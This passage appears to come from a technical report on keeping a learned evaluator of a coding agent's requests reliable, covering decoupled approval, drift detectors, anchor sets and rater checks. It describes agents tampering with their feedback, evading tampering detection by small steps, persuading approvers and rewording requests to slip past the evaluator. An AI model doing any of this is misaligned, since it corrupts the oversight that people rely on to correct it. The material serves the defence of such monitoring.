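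Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in this kind of training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt becomes a bug report. They add that the reward has to capture what users want. In a test of an earlier version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures suggest users were happier, but they are too close to the training signals to rule out cheating.

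The argument works best for failures that many users notice quickly. Composer's avoidance of edits affected enough conversations to show up in an average. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users would hardly have changed an average, and those users would have given it good ratings. When users of the booking chatbot rated the conversation, they couldn't see that the booking had failed. Real travellers would find out eventually, but someone would then have to connect their complaint to that conversation. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too soon for many harms from a coding agent to appear.

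The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment couldn't complain later, warn others or switch to another product. The experiment therefore leaves out the kind of correction that Cursor relies on, and may exaggerate how long overt cheating would last. It is still a good reason to look separately at users who approve unusually often, and at actions whose results users can't see when they give feedback.

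### Separating approval from action

An agent can corrupt its feedback more easily when the feedback concerns the action it has just taken. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the action taken from the action evaluated. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other. Only that approval affects training.

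Suppose an agent spends half its time on honest work, which deserves an approval of 1, and half on tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the recorded approval. The average recorded approvals are:

| Training method | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, if tampering raises every approval | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, if tampering raises only approvals of tampering | 1 | 5 |

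The agent learns to tamper under ordinary approval. Decoupling makes the 10 extra points equally likely to go to either kind of query, so honest work keeps its one-point lead.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let $k$ be the action in the query, $\delta(k)$ its deserved approval, $c$ the corruption caused by the action taken, and $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. Since $c$ and $k$ are independent, the average update is

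$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the corruption drops out on average.

The third row of the table shows where this fails. If an agent persuades a programmer that force-pushes are harmless, it raises approval only for later force-pushes, so the effect doesn't cancel out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough. In the example, an agent that tampered 5% of the time would record an average approval of only 0.5 for tampering, which is still lower than for honest work.

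They tested the method in a 3D game where the agent collects apples and can alter its recorded feedback by pushing two blocks. An agent with ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes. With one training method, using approval reduced this to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose rewards couldn't be altered. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Penalising detected tampering didn't work, because the agent learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. The approvals came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with careless approvers.

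The company could have the agent draft two requests for a task, submit one to the evaluator as usual, and send the other, without running it, to a programmer for a verdict. The programmer would have to imagine the result, which is harder than looking at it. For dangerous actions, asking the programmer before the action runs is simpler and stops the action from affecting its own approval. But a misleading description can still sway the programmer in both designs.

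Each safeguard therefore deals with only part of the agent's influence:

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of human verdicts from each agent version | Domination of the data by the favoured version | Requests that no current version makes |
| Fresh human verdicts on each new agent | Reliance on tests of older agents | Careless or biased approvers |
| Counting refusals by kind | Blind spots that averages hide | Kinds that nobody thought to count |
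| Assigning approvers independently of the agent | The option of picking a lenient approver | The agent's choice of requests and descriptions |
| Rotating agents among teams | Some of the benefit of making one team lenient | Changes that affect every team |
| Rewarding only the current approval | Most of the benefit of influence that pays off later | Deception that works immediately |
| Filtering training data with another judge | Harm that the judge recognises | Subtler harm and shared blind spots |
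| Decoupled approval | Tampering that raises all approvals equally | Persuasion about one kind of request |

Several of these safeguards use the same scarce expert time. If the company divided 65 expert labels a week evenly among all combinations of two agent versions and ten kinds of request, each combination would get about three. It would do better to cover the most dangerous kinds of request every week and rotate through the others.

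## Detecting that the standard has moved

Sixty-five expert labels a week can't cover every kind of request in detail, so the company also needs cheaper signs that something has changed. It has four main options:

| What to watch | Needs human verdicts | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the evaluator and people | Yes | A change in the right answers or in the evaluator | A change that people and evaluator share |
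| Share of requests allowed | No | A stricter or laxer evaluator, or a new mix of requests | Two changes that cancel out |
| Distribution of the evaluator's scores | No | More requests that the evaluator is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| Features of the requests, such as commands and folders | No | New kinds of work | A new right answer to a familiar request |

The last gap in the table is a hard limit, because nobody can detect a change in the right answers from unlabelled cases if the cases look the same as before (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*). The upload folder that now holds customer records is an example. Only a person who knew about the move could have shown that the verdicts had become wrong.

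Watching features also sets off alarms about harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, note that the same shift in the data can ruin one classifier and leave another unaffected, depending on what each has learned. They instead count the cases that fall in a classifier's zone of uncertainty. On ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, this method gave far fewer false alarms than watching features and did about as well as a detector that had every label. The company could, for example, track the share of requests that score between 0.4 and 0.6. If its agent had learned to reword borderline requests, scores might also cluster just above the threshold.

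Several signals together are more reliable than one. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combines six, including late-arriving error rates, the model's uncertainty, and the distance between new cases and the training data. Only two of the six use labels, so a company that took a simple majority vote could still miss a change like the one in the upload folder.

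Disagreement with people is the most informative sign that a judge's standard has moved, but a single overall rate can hide an increase in the share of bad outputs it passes. Netflix uses LLM judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure separately how many bad explanations a judge rejects and how many good ones it passes. During tests, raters label about 300 fresh explanations a week, and the team retunes a judge when its agreement with the raters falls. If 10% of such a sample were bad, the rate of correct rejections would be estimated from 30 cases. If the true rate were 80%, that estimate would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. One week's labels might therefore be too few to confirm that a judge had become noticeably laxer.

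### DDM: comparing the error rate with its own best

A detector is a rule for raising an alarm based on one of these signals. The calculations below assume that the company's 1,000 weekly verdicts come from a random sample of all requests, both allowed and refused. An error is any case where the evaluator and the programmer disagree.

The best-known rule is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It works as follows:

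1. After the $i$-th verdict, compute the share of errors so far, $p_i$, and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. If $p_i + s_i$ is the lowest yet, store the two values as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, give a warning and start saving examples.
4. If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, raise an alarm and train a new model on the examples saved since the warning.

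If the error falls back before it reaches the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false. The method needs more than 30 verdicts for its normal approximation to be reasonable.

Suppose the lowest error is 10%, after 1,000 verdicts. The standard error is then

$$s_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

DDM gives a warning when the error rate plus its current standard error reaches about 11.9%, and an alarm when it reaches about 12.8%. If the error on new verdicts suddenly doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises slowly because the 1,000 earlier verdicts still count. On average, the warning comes after about 106 new verdicts and the alarm after about 240. With 10,000 earlier verdicts, the alarm would come after about 640. A long good record therefore slows DDM, just as it slows a running average.

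DDM assumes that verdicts are independent, that correct answers arrive promptly, and that a model's error falls or stays level while nothing changes. Multipliers lower than 2 and 3 would give earlier alarms but more false ones. A short gap between warning and alarm points to a fast change, according to *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama et al., 2013).

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on Australian electricity prices. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong, while one trained only on the data DDM selected got 10.4% wrong, which equalled the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. DDM therefore chose good training data, but the test can't confirm that it detected changes correctly, because nobody knows when the pattern in the prices changed.

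The automatic retraining in step 4 would be dangerous for the company. If a week of careless approvals caused the alarm, the new evaluator would learn only from that week. In the example above, its whole training set would be about 134 verdicts. Gomes and colleagues also warn that a model trained on so little data may be unstable, and suggest notifying a person before replacing the old one.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley: adding up small excesses

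CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of evidence that the error has risen. Each disagreement adds to the total and each agreement subtracts from it, but the total never goes below zero, so a long good record can't build up credit. In the version described by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the amount added is the logarithm of how much likelier the new observation is after the change than before it:

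$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions before and after the change. For a rise in error from 10% to 20%, a disagreement adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and an agreement subtracts about 0.12. The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a small shift in an average, starting at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations later, whereas a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

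Theory gives the exchange rate between the two. If the company tolerates a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ per verdict, it can set $b = |\log\alpha|$, and the delay is then roughly

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions. When $\alpha$ is small and observations are independent, no detector can do much better. For a jump from 10% to 20%, $D$ is about 0.044. With one false alarm in 10,000 verdicts, the delay is about 210 verdicts, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 50. The size of the change matters far more. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 4,400 verdicts, which is more than four weeks of the company's feedback.

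CUSUM in this form needs to know both error rates in advance. The Page-Hinkley test does without them by comparing each observation with the average so far:

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_T - \min_{t \le T} m_t > \lambda$$

For the company, $x_t$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and $\bar{x}_t$ is the average up to that point. The allowance $\delta$ sets how large a rise to ignore, and $\lambda$ sets how much evidence is needed to raise an alarm. Raising either reduces false alarms but delays detection.

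The moving average is also a weakness, because it adjusts to any change that lasts long enough. In CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, the default settings are $\delta = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 50$, with a slight discount on old evidence. After 1,000 verdicts at 10% error, a jump to 20% would take about 750 verdicts to trigger an alarm. A jump to 12% would normally never trigger one because, chance fluctuations aside, the statistic would peak at about 11 and then decline as the average caught up.

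### ADWIN: looking for the best place to cut

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at many points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to guess its length.

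A simple version takes its threshold from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray. For parts with $n_0$ and $n_1$ verdicts, it requires a difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\log\frac{2}{\delta'}}$$

where $\delta'$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm divided by the number of cuts. With a 1% chance for the whole window and 1,000 verdicts on each side, the averages must differ by about 11 points. A larger permitted chance lowers the threshold. Lu and colleagues report a proof that this one setting limits both false alarms and missed changes.

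Suppose again that the error jumps from 10% to 20%. The detectors need roughly these numbers of verdicts, leaving chance fluctuations aside:

| Detector | After 1,000 calm verdicts | After 10,000 calm verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| CUSUM, one false alarm in 10,000 | 210 | 210 |
| Page-Hinkley, default settings | 750 | 560 |
| ADWIN, simple version | 2,000 | 790 |

The settings give different numbers of false alarms, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. It does show that a long calm period slows DDM down but helps ADWIN by giving it a more precise older average for comparison. Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative for an error rate near 10%, and a bound that used the low variance would allow earlier detection.

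A simpler approach is to run an ordinary significance test on recent verdicts every time a new one arrives, but each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, such a test at the 5% level raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley test kept false alarms within its set limit but detected a real change of judge model only 8% of the time. Tests that remain valid under continuous checking avoid the ordinary test's inflated false-alarm rate.

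False alarms do more than waste effort. Sethi and Kantardzic note that experts lose trust in a detector that raises too many, and that an adversary could provoke alarms to use up the labelling budget. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that no fixed threshold is best in all situations. After each alarm, its method briefly runs three models side by side to test whether the alarm was late, well timed or false. The company would have to judge those models by something better than their agreement with careless approvers.

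### When labels arrive late or never

All these calculations assume that human verdicts arrive immediately. Gomes and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 100,000 artificial cases generated by the AGRAWAL program, with abrupt changes after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 cases. They ran a group of ten models, using ADWIN to determine when to start afresh. With immediate labels, most detections came right after the changes. When every label arrived 10,000 cases late, the detections came about 10,000 cases late too. In the meantime, accuracy stayed below 50% for long periods, although guessing would have been right half the time.

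If the damage from a bad upload takes a month to come to light, the company will have updated its learning evaluator four times by then. The alarm will concern a version that is no longer in use, so no one can interpret it unless the log records which version gave each verdict.

Missing labels also make detection slower. CUSUM needs 210 verdicts, which the programmers would supply within a day or two. At 65 labels a week, the experts would take more than three weeks. If the expert labels were divided equally among ten kinds of request, it would take 32 weeks to detect a doubling of the error in one kind.

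When labels cover only refusals, a detector can register drift as improvement. Suppose the evaluator becomes too lenient and starts allowing borderline requests, which programmers disagreed about most often. The remaining refusals are the clear cases, so measured disagreement falls. DDM would store the lower rate as its new best and give no warning, because it only reacts to rising error.

### What a benchmark of detectors shows

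Researchers have found it hard to say which detector is best, partly because nobody knows when real data changed. Artificial data solves that problem but may be unrealistically simple. Results also depend on the length of the data stream and on whether researchers tuned a detector on its test data.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, put known changes into seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing trend, then introduced an abrupt or gradual change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type. A detection counted only if it came within a set period. They tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. The score combined the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected.

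Two of the four types of change matter most here. In one, the correct label for a whole class of cases changes, as it would if the company reversed its policy on one kind of upload. In the other, cases with high values of some feature disappear, as when an agent stops making certain requests. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 14 worst, were:

| Detector | New labels, abrupt | New labels, gradual | Missing cases, abrupt | Missing cases, gradual |
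|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| CUSUM | 9.2 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Page-Hinkley | 10.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| ABCD(X), features only | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

STEPD, which compares accuracy on a recent window with overall accuracy, and SEED, which compares parts of a window as ADWIN does, did well on most types of change. Page-Hinkley did poorly even after tuning, which agrees with Li's result. ABCD(X), which uses only the features, was the best detector when an abrupt change scrambled the order of the features, but it was nearly useless when only the labels changed. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

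The classifier in this benchmark kept learning after every case, so it resembles a learning evaluator more closely than a fixed model would. But it always learned from the right answer, which it received immediately. The benchmark also leaves out continuous change, which is probably how a slow shift in what programmers let through would happen. SEED or STEPD would be a sensible first choice for the company, but their ranks don't show how well they would work when the feedback itself is drifting.

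### When the evaluator and its approvers move together

Every detector that watches disagreement has a blind spot when the evaluator learns from the people it is compared with. Suppose that 30% of requests should be refused under the company's intended standard. The programmers gradually become more lenient, and each week they let through another 2% of all requests that they would have refused the week before. Each weekend the evaluator learns their latest standard perfectly. These figures are invented:

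| Week | Programmers refuse | Evaluator refuses | They disagree on | Evaluator departs from intended standard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 24% | 26% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 2% | 8% |
| 7 | 16% | 18% | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | 12% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| 11 | 8% | 10% | 2% | 20% |

By week 11 the evaluator allows two thirds of the requests it should refuse, yet it disagrees with the programmers as often as before. DDM would measure a steady 2% error rate with a shrinking standard error, which is the pattern expected of a healthy model. CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN wouldn't detect a change either.

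Disagreement here measures how far the programmers moved in the past week, while the damage depends on how far they have moved in total. If the evaluator closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between its standard and theirs each weekend, and the programmers move by $v$ points a week, the gap grows toward $v/\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ it stays at 2 points. With $\eta = 0.1$ it would be about 14 points by week 11, and with a frozen evaluator it would be 22. The faster an evaluator learns from its approvers, the less of their drift appears as disagreement. DDM and similar methods therefore work best with a model that stays fixed until they raise an alarm.

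Other signals help a little. The evaluator's refusal rate falls noticeably, from 30% to 10%, but it would fall just as much if the agent had learned to make safer requests. If the agent made riskier requests while the standard loosened, the rate might not fall at all, just as the overall share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena barely moved while voters became harsher. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In the table, the programmer is always more lenient than the evaluator, whereas random slips would go both ways. But once the programmers' standard stops shifting, the evaluator catches up to the same wrong standard and this sign disappears too.

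Better human labels reduce the risk but don't remove it. Netflix trains and calibrates its raters, who should be far more careful than programmers clicking "approve". But its writing experts produce guidelines that serve as both the raters' instructions and the starting point for the judges' rubrics. If the team applied a mistaken revision of those guidelines to both the instructions and the rubrics, Kong and colleagues' weekly agreement figure could stay high.

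The company therefore needs to compare the evaluator with something that doesn't learn from the same feedback. The cheapest option is a frozen copy of an early version, which judges current requests but can't allow or refuse them. In week 11 of the example, the copy from week 1 would disagree with the current evaluator on 20% of requests. That would show that the standard had moved, but not which version was right. The old copy may also be unreliable on kinds of request it never learned.

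An anchor set, a fixed set of cases with frozen human labels, also supplies the right answers. If 30 of 100 such cases should be refused, the evaluator would get all 30 right in week 1 and only 10 in week 11. The company has to keep these cases out of the training data, or the evaluator could learn to answer them correctly while drifting on everything else. It also has to correct a frozen label when its own policy changes, as with the folder that now holds customer records. The programmers whose verdicts the anchor set is meant to check shouldn't be the ones who approve that correction.

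## Finding the cause of a detected change

Suppose an alarm goes off because the programmers' disagreement with the evaluator has risen from 5% to 10%. The company could restore an older coding agent, restore an older evaluator, or ask its programmers to read more carefully, but each of these would help with only one cause. To find the right one, it can compare two things that differ in a single respect:

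| Possible cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Requests arising from last month's tasks and this month's | Agent and evaluator versions |
| A changed agent | Requests from the old and new agent versions | Tasks and evaluator version |
| Changed approvers | Their past and present verdicts | Requests |
| A changed evaluator | Its past and present verdicts | Requests, with frozen human labels |
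| The evaluator's own effect | Groups with and without the current evaluator's verdicts | Everything else, on average, through random assignment |

Several causes can act together, and the weekly update changes the evaluator by design, so the company often needs to know how much each cause contributed.

The pattern of a change gives some evidence of its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulated data streams with changes of different origins and found that they produced different patterns. But the pattern alone doesn't show whether the evaluator caused the change because, as Fybish and Susnjak explain, a model's own effect and outside changes can each alter either the mix of cases or the right answers.

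### Separating new cases from new disagreements

Disagreement can rise because the agent makes more of the requests that people and the evaluator always disagreed about. Suppose the figures are:

| | Routine commands | Uploads | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests before | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Disagreement before | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| Share of requests after | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Disagreement after | 4% | 24% | 10% |

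*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits such a change by comparing both periods on a shared mix of cases. With a mix of 80% routine commands and 20% uploads, disagreement would be 6% at the old rates and 8% at the new ones. Two of the five points therefore come from more disagreement about uploads, and the other three from the larger number of uploads. Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain gaps between groups, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes.

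The split depends on which shared mix the company uses. More disagreement about uploads would account for only one point if the company used the old mix instead, and three points if it used the new mix. The shared mix also can't include a kind of request that appears in only one of the periods.

The extra uploads could come from a change in the agent or in its tasks. To find out which, the company can give this month's tasks to last month's agent, with the same evaluator and without running the commands. If about 30% of the old agent's requests are uploads, the tasks have changed, but if only 10% are, the agent has changed.

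### Checking whether the approvers have changed

The extra disagreement about uploads could still come from the programmers. Exam boards have a similar problem with the people who mark answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes a common check called trend scoring, in which markers re-mark answers from an earlier occasion.

The company could mix 100 requests from the spring into its programmers' current queue, without running them. Suppose the programmers refused 30 of these in the spring, but now allow 15 of those 30 and refuse five they used to allow. If they were just inconsistent, the changes would tend to go equally in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time, so the programmers have probably become more lenient.

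People also disagree with each other when nothing has changed, so the company needs a standard for how much disagreement is too much. For items worth two or three points in its national school assessment, the US statistics agency NCES says agreement between old and new marks should be within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between markers. In the example, the programmers' old and new verdicts agree on 80 of the 100 requests. If two programmers agreed on 90% in the spring, the drop to 80% would be large enough to investigate by that standard.

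A frozen model can also serve as a comparison, because it can judge the same current cases as the people. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) used one to study whether reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, had changed what they reward. A change in the papers would affect both the reviewers' scores and the model's, so the difference between the two trends measures the change in the reviewers. This works even if the model's scores are wrong, as long as they are wrong in the same way every year.

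In the earlier example of increasingly lenient programmers, a frozen copy of the evaluator would keep refusing 30% of requests while the programmers refused fewer and fewer, which would suggest that the programmers had changed. But if the agent has learned wordings that the old evaluator accepts, the frozen copy will also refuse fewer requests, and the comparison will understate how much more lenient the programmers have become.

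New reviewers who score differently can also make it look as if the agent has changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) allows for this in a production system by comparing each reviewer's scores only with other scores from the same reviewer. With this comparison, scores for conversation structure rose by 0.11 standard deviations a month. They still rose by 0.08 a month within periods when the deployed version stayed the same, although that estimate is less certain. New versions can't have caused the rise within those periods, but easier conversations could have, and so could reviewers all becoming more lenient.

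### Anchor sets and bets against an unchanged judge

The company can check whether the evaluator has changed by having it judge the same cases again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that scores can change when the judge changes but the answers don't. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive versions of several language models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One new version scored the essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor. If a school had switched to the new version between two equally good year groups, the second group would have appeared much worse.

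Re-marking 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect. The right size for an anchor set therefore depends on the smallest shift that would matter.

Li uses anchors, a set of items whose human labels never change, to decide whether a fall in an AI product's scores comes from the product or from the judge. One test continuously checks the judge's scores on new outputs for signs of falling quality. At regular intervals, the current judge also re-scores one anchor chosen at random, and a second test checks these scores for changes. The anchors aren't part of the product's output, so a worse product can't affect their scores, and a change in them means the judge has changed.

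Let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human label, both between 0 and 1. Li rescales the gap between them so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

The baseline $g_0$ is the average gap before monitoring begins. The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has become more lenient. It starts with one unit of money, and after each check the amount becomes

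$$M_n = M_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_n(g_n-g_0)\big)$$

The bet $\lambda_n$ sets the stake and may depend only on earlier checks. A matching series of bets, with the sign of the gap reversed, tests for a stricter judge.

If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $b$ units to $1/b$, however long the betting continues. At a threshold of 40, each series has at most a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, or 5% for the two together. This makes the test anytime-valid, so the company can look at it after every check and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

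Suppose the rescaled gap is always 0.05 above its baseline, which is 0.10 on the original scale. With a bet of 1, each check multiplies the money by 1.05. Ignoring noise, the number of checks needed to reach 40 is

$$n = \frac{\log 40}{\log 1.05} \approx 76$$

If one case in ten is an anchor, that takes 760 cases.

Yes-or-no verdicts make the evidence more uneven. Suppose the company's evaluator agreed with every anchor label at the start and now wrongly approves one anchor in ten. The average gap is again 0.05 above the baseline, but the money grows by half at each wrong approval and otherwise stays the same. Reaching 40 takes ten wrong approvals, which means about 100 checks or 1,000 cases.

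Li's judge may change without warning, but the company knows that its evaluator changes every weekend, so it can run the whole anchor set before and after each update. It should compare the new results with those from the last version its experts checked, because comparing them with the previous week's results could miss a slow drift.

Regular checks during the week are still useful if the evaluator runs on a model rented from a provider. If the evaluator's verdicts on the anchors change, the company can load last week's prompt and stored cases and run the anchors again. If the verdicts match last week's, the weekend update caused the change. If they don't, the provider has probably changed the model.

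### Deciding between the judge and the product

The quality test can also sound when the judge changes, because a stricter judge gives lower scores to equally good work. Li's rule therefore allows a waiting period of $W$ cases after a quality alarm:

- If the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm or within $W$ cases after it, the judge gets the blame.
- If the quality alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within $W$ cases, the product gets the blame.
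- If neither alarm sounds, the rule reports no change.

When both alarms sound close together, the rule attributes the change to the judge, even if the product has also become worse. The low scores can't be trusted until someone recalibrates the judge, so a real decline in quality may go unnoticed until then.

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 cases with a change after the first 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five cases. With a waiting period of 300 cases, the numbers of correct results were:

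| What had changed | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A more lenient model had silently replaced the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge had a stricter prompt, in half the runs alongside a worse product | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Only the product had become worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The first row is a weaker test of attribution than it seems. The quality test detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so the rule was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. The stricter prompt is a better test because it caused false quality alarms. Waiting longer helped with that prompt. On assistant replies, raising the waiting period from 50 to 300 cases increased the number of correct attributions from 91 to 110 out of 120 runs.

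Too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis as well as missed alarms. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 cases, Li's test detected the silent replacement in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially made the judge much harsher and used a short waiting period, the quality alarm usually came first. The rule then attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed, which could have led a team to roll back a good product.

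On assistant replies, Li's test raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs without a change, compared with 75% for the usual rolling test.

For the company, "the product" would include both the agent and its tasks, so the company would still need to run the old agent on current tasks to separate the two. Li's rule also doesn't account for approvers. If the evaluator has become more lenient by learning from careless approvals, the anchors will show that it changed, but the company will need the trend-scoring check on the programmers to find out why.

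### What an average gap can hide

An evaluator can change a lot while its average gap stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The new Gemma model was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The company's evaluator could similarly become laxer about uploads and stricter about branch deletions with no change in its overall refusal rate.

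The new Mistral model failed in a different way. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend three checks on about 200 judge calls, in this order:

1. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good cases from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
2. If it ranks cases differently by more than the variation between repeated runs of the same version, re-score the old cases or keep the old judge.
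3. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of cases cross the cutoff, recalibrate the scores.

The thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen. The same rule, left unchanged, then indicated that recalibration was needed for two later pairs of commercial models, and a larger test on one pair supported that diagnosis. An evaluator that only allows or refuses requests produces no scores to rank, but the company can count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately for each kind of request.

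### CheckerBoard detection of performative drift

The evaluator may have caused the change in requests itself. Ordinary drift detectors can't show this, because they react to performative drift and to outside changes in the same way. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment called CheckerBoard detection:

1. Divide the range of one feature, such as the size of an upload, into bands. Give cases in alternate bands opposite verdicts, whatever the model would have said.
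2. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, swap the verdicts between the bands. Keep swapping after every trial.
3. For each trial, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. Record how the density of cases with correct verdicts changed, and do the same for cases with incorrect verdicts.
4. Use a statistical test to see whether the two sets of changes differ.

If the agent sends more of whatever gets through, small uploads should become more common while the pattern allows them, and large ones should become more common after the swap. A new project might also bring more small uploads, but there would be no reason to expect that increase to match the pattern's timing.

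Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mostly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which a verdict could make similar cases more likely. The method detected this effect, called performative drift, more often in longer trials at every strength, because the drift had more time to build up. Even with 2,500 cases per trial, it detected very weak drift less often. When there was no performative drift, the method still reported it in 0% to 20% of runs. The upper end of that range is much higher than the 1% expected from the test's significance level.

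Detection also depends on how many cases follow the pattern. In one set of simulations, the remaining cases went to an ordinary classifier with a fixed threshold:

| Cases under the pattern | Detection with wide bands | Detection with narrow bands |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |

The fixed classifier itself affected the stream, quickly driving it to a stable state with no further drift to detect. The company might therefore find nothing if it ran the experiment after its agent had fully adapted to the evaluator. About a quarter of the cases were enough to show the pattern when the rest went to a classifier that answered at random.

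The method worked well under sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. A gradual change could make it give a wrong result if a group of cases moved from one band to another during a trial. On credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, it detected nothing at any strength. It may also fail for a company whose dangerous requests are similarly rare.

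The bigger problem is that verdicts follow the pattern whether or not they are right. If 1% of 100,000 requests are dangerous and the pattern allows half of them, about 500 dangerous actions will go ahead. The trials must also last long enough for the agent to respond. If the company retrains its agent monthly, each trial would take at least a month, with harmless requests refused throughout.

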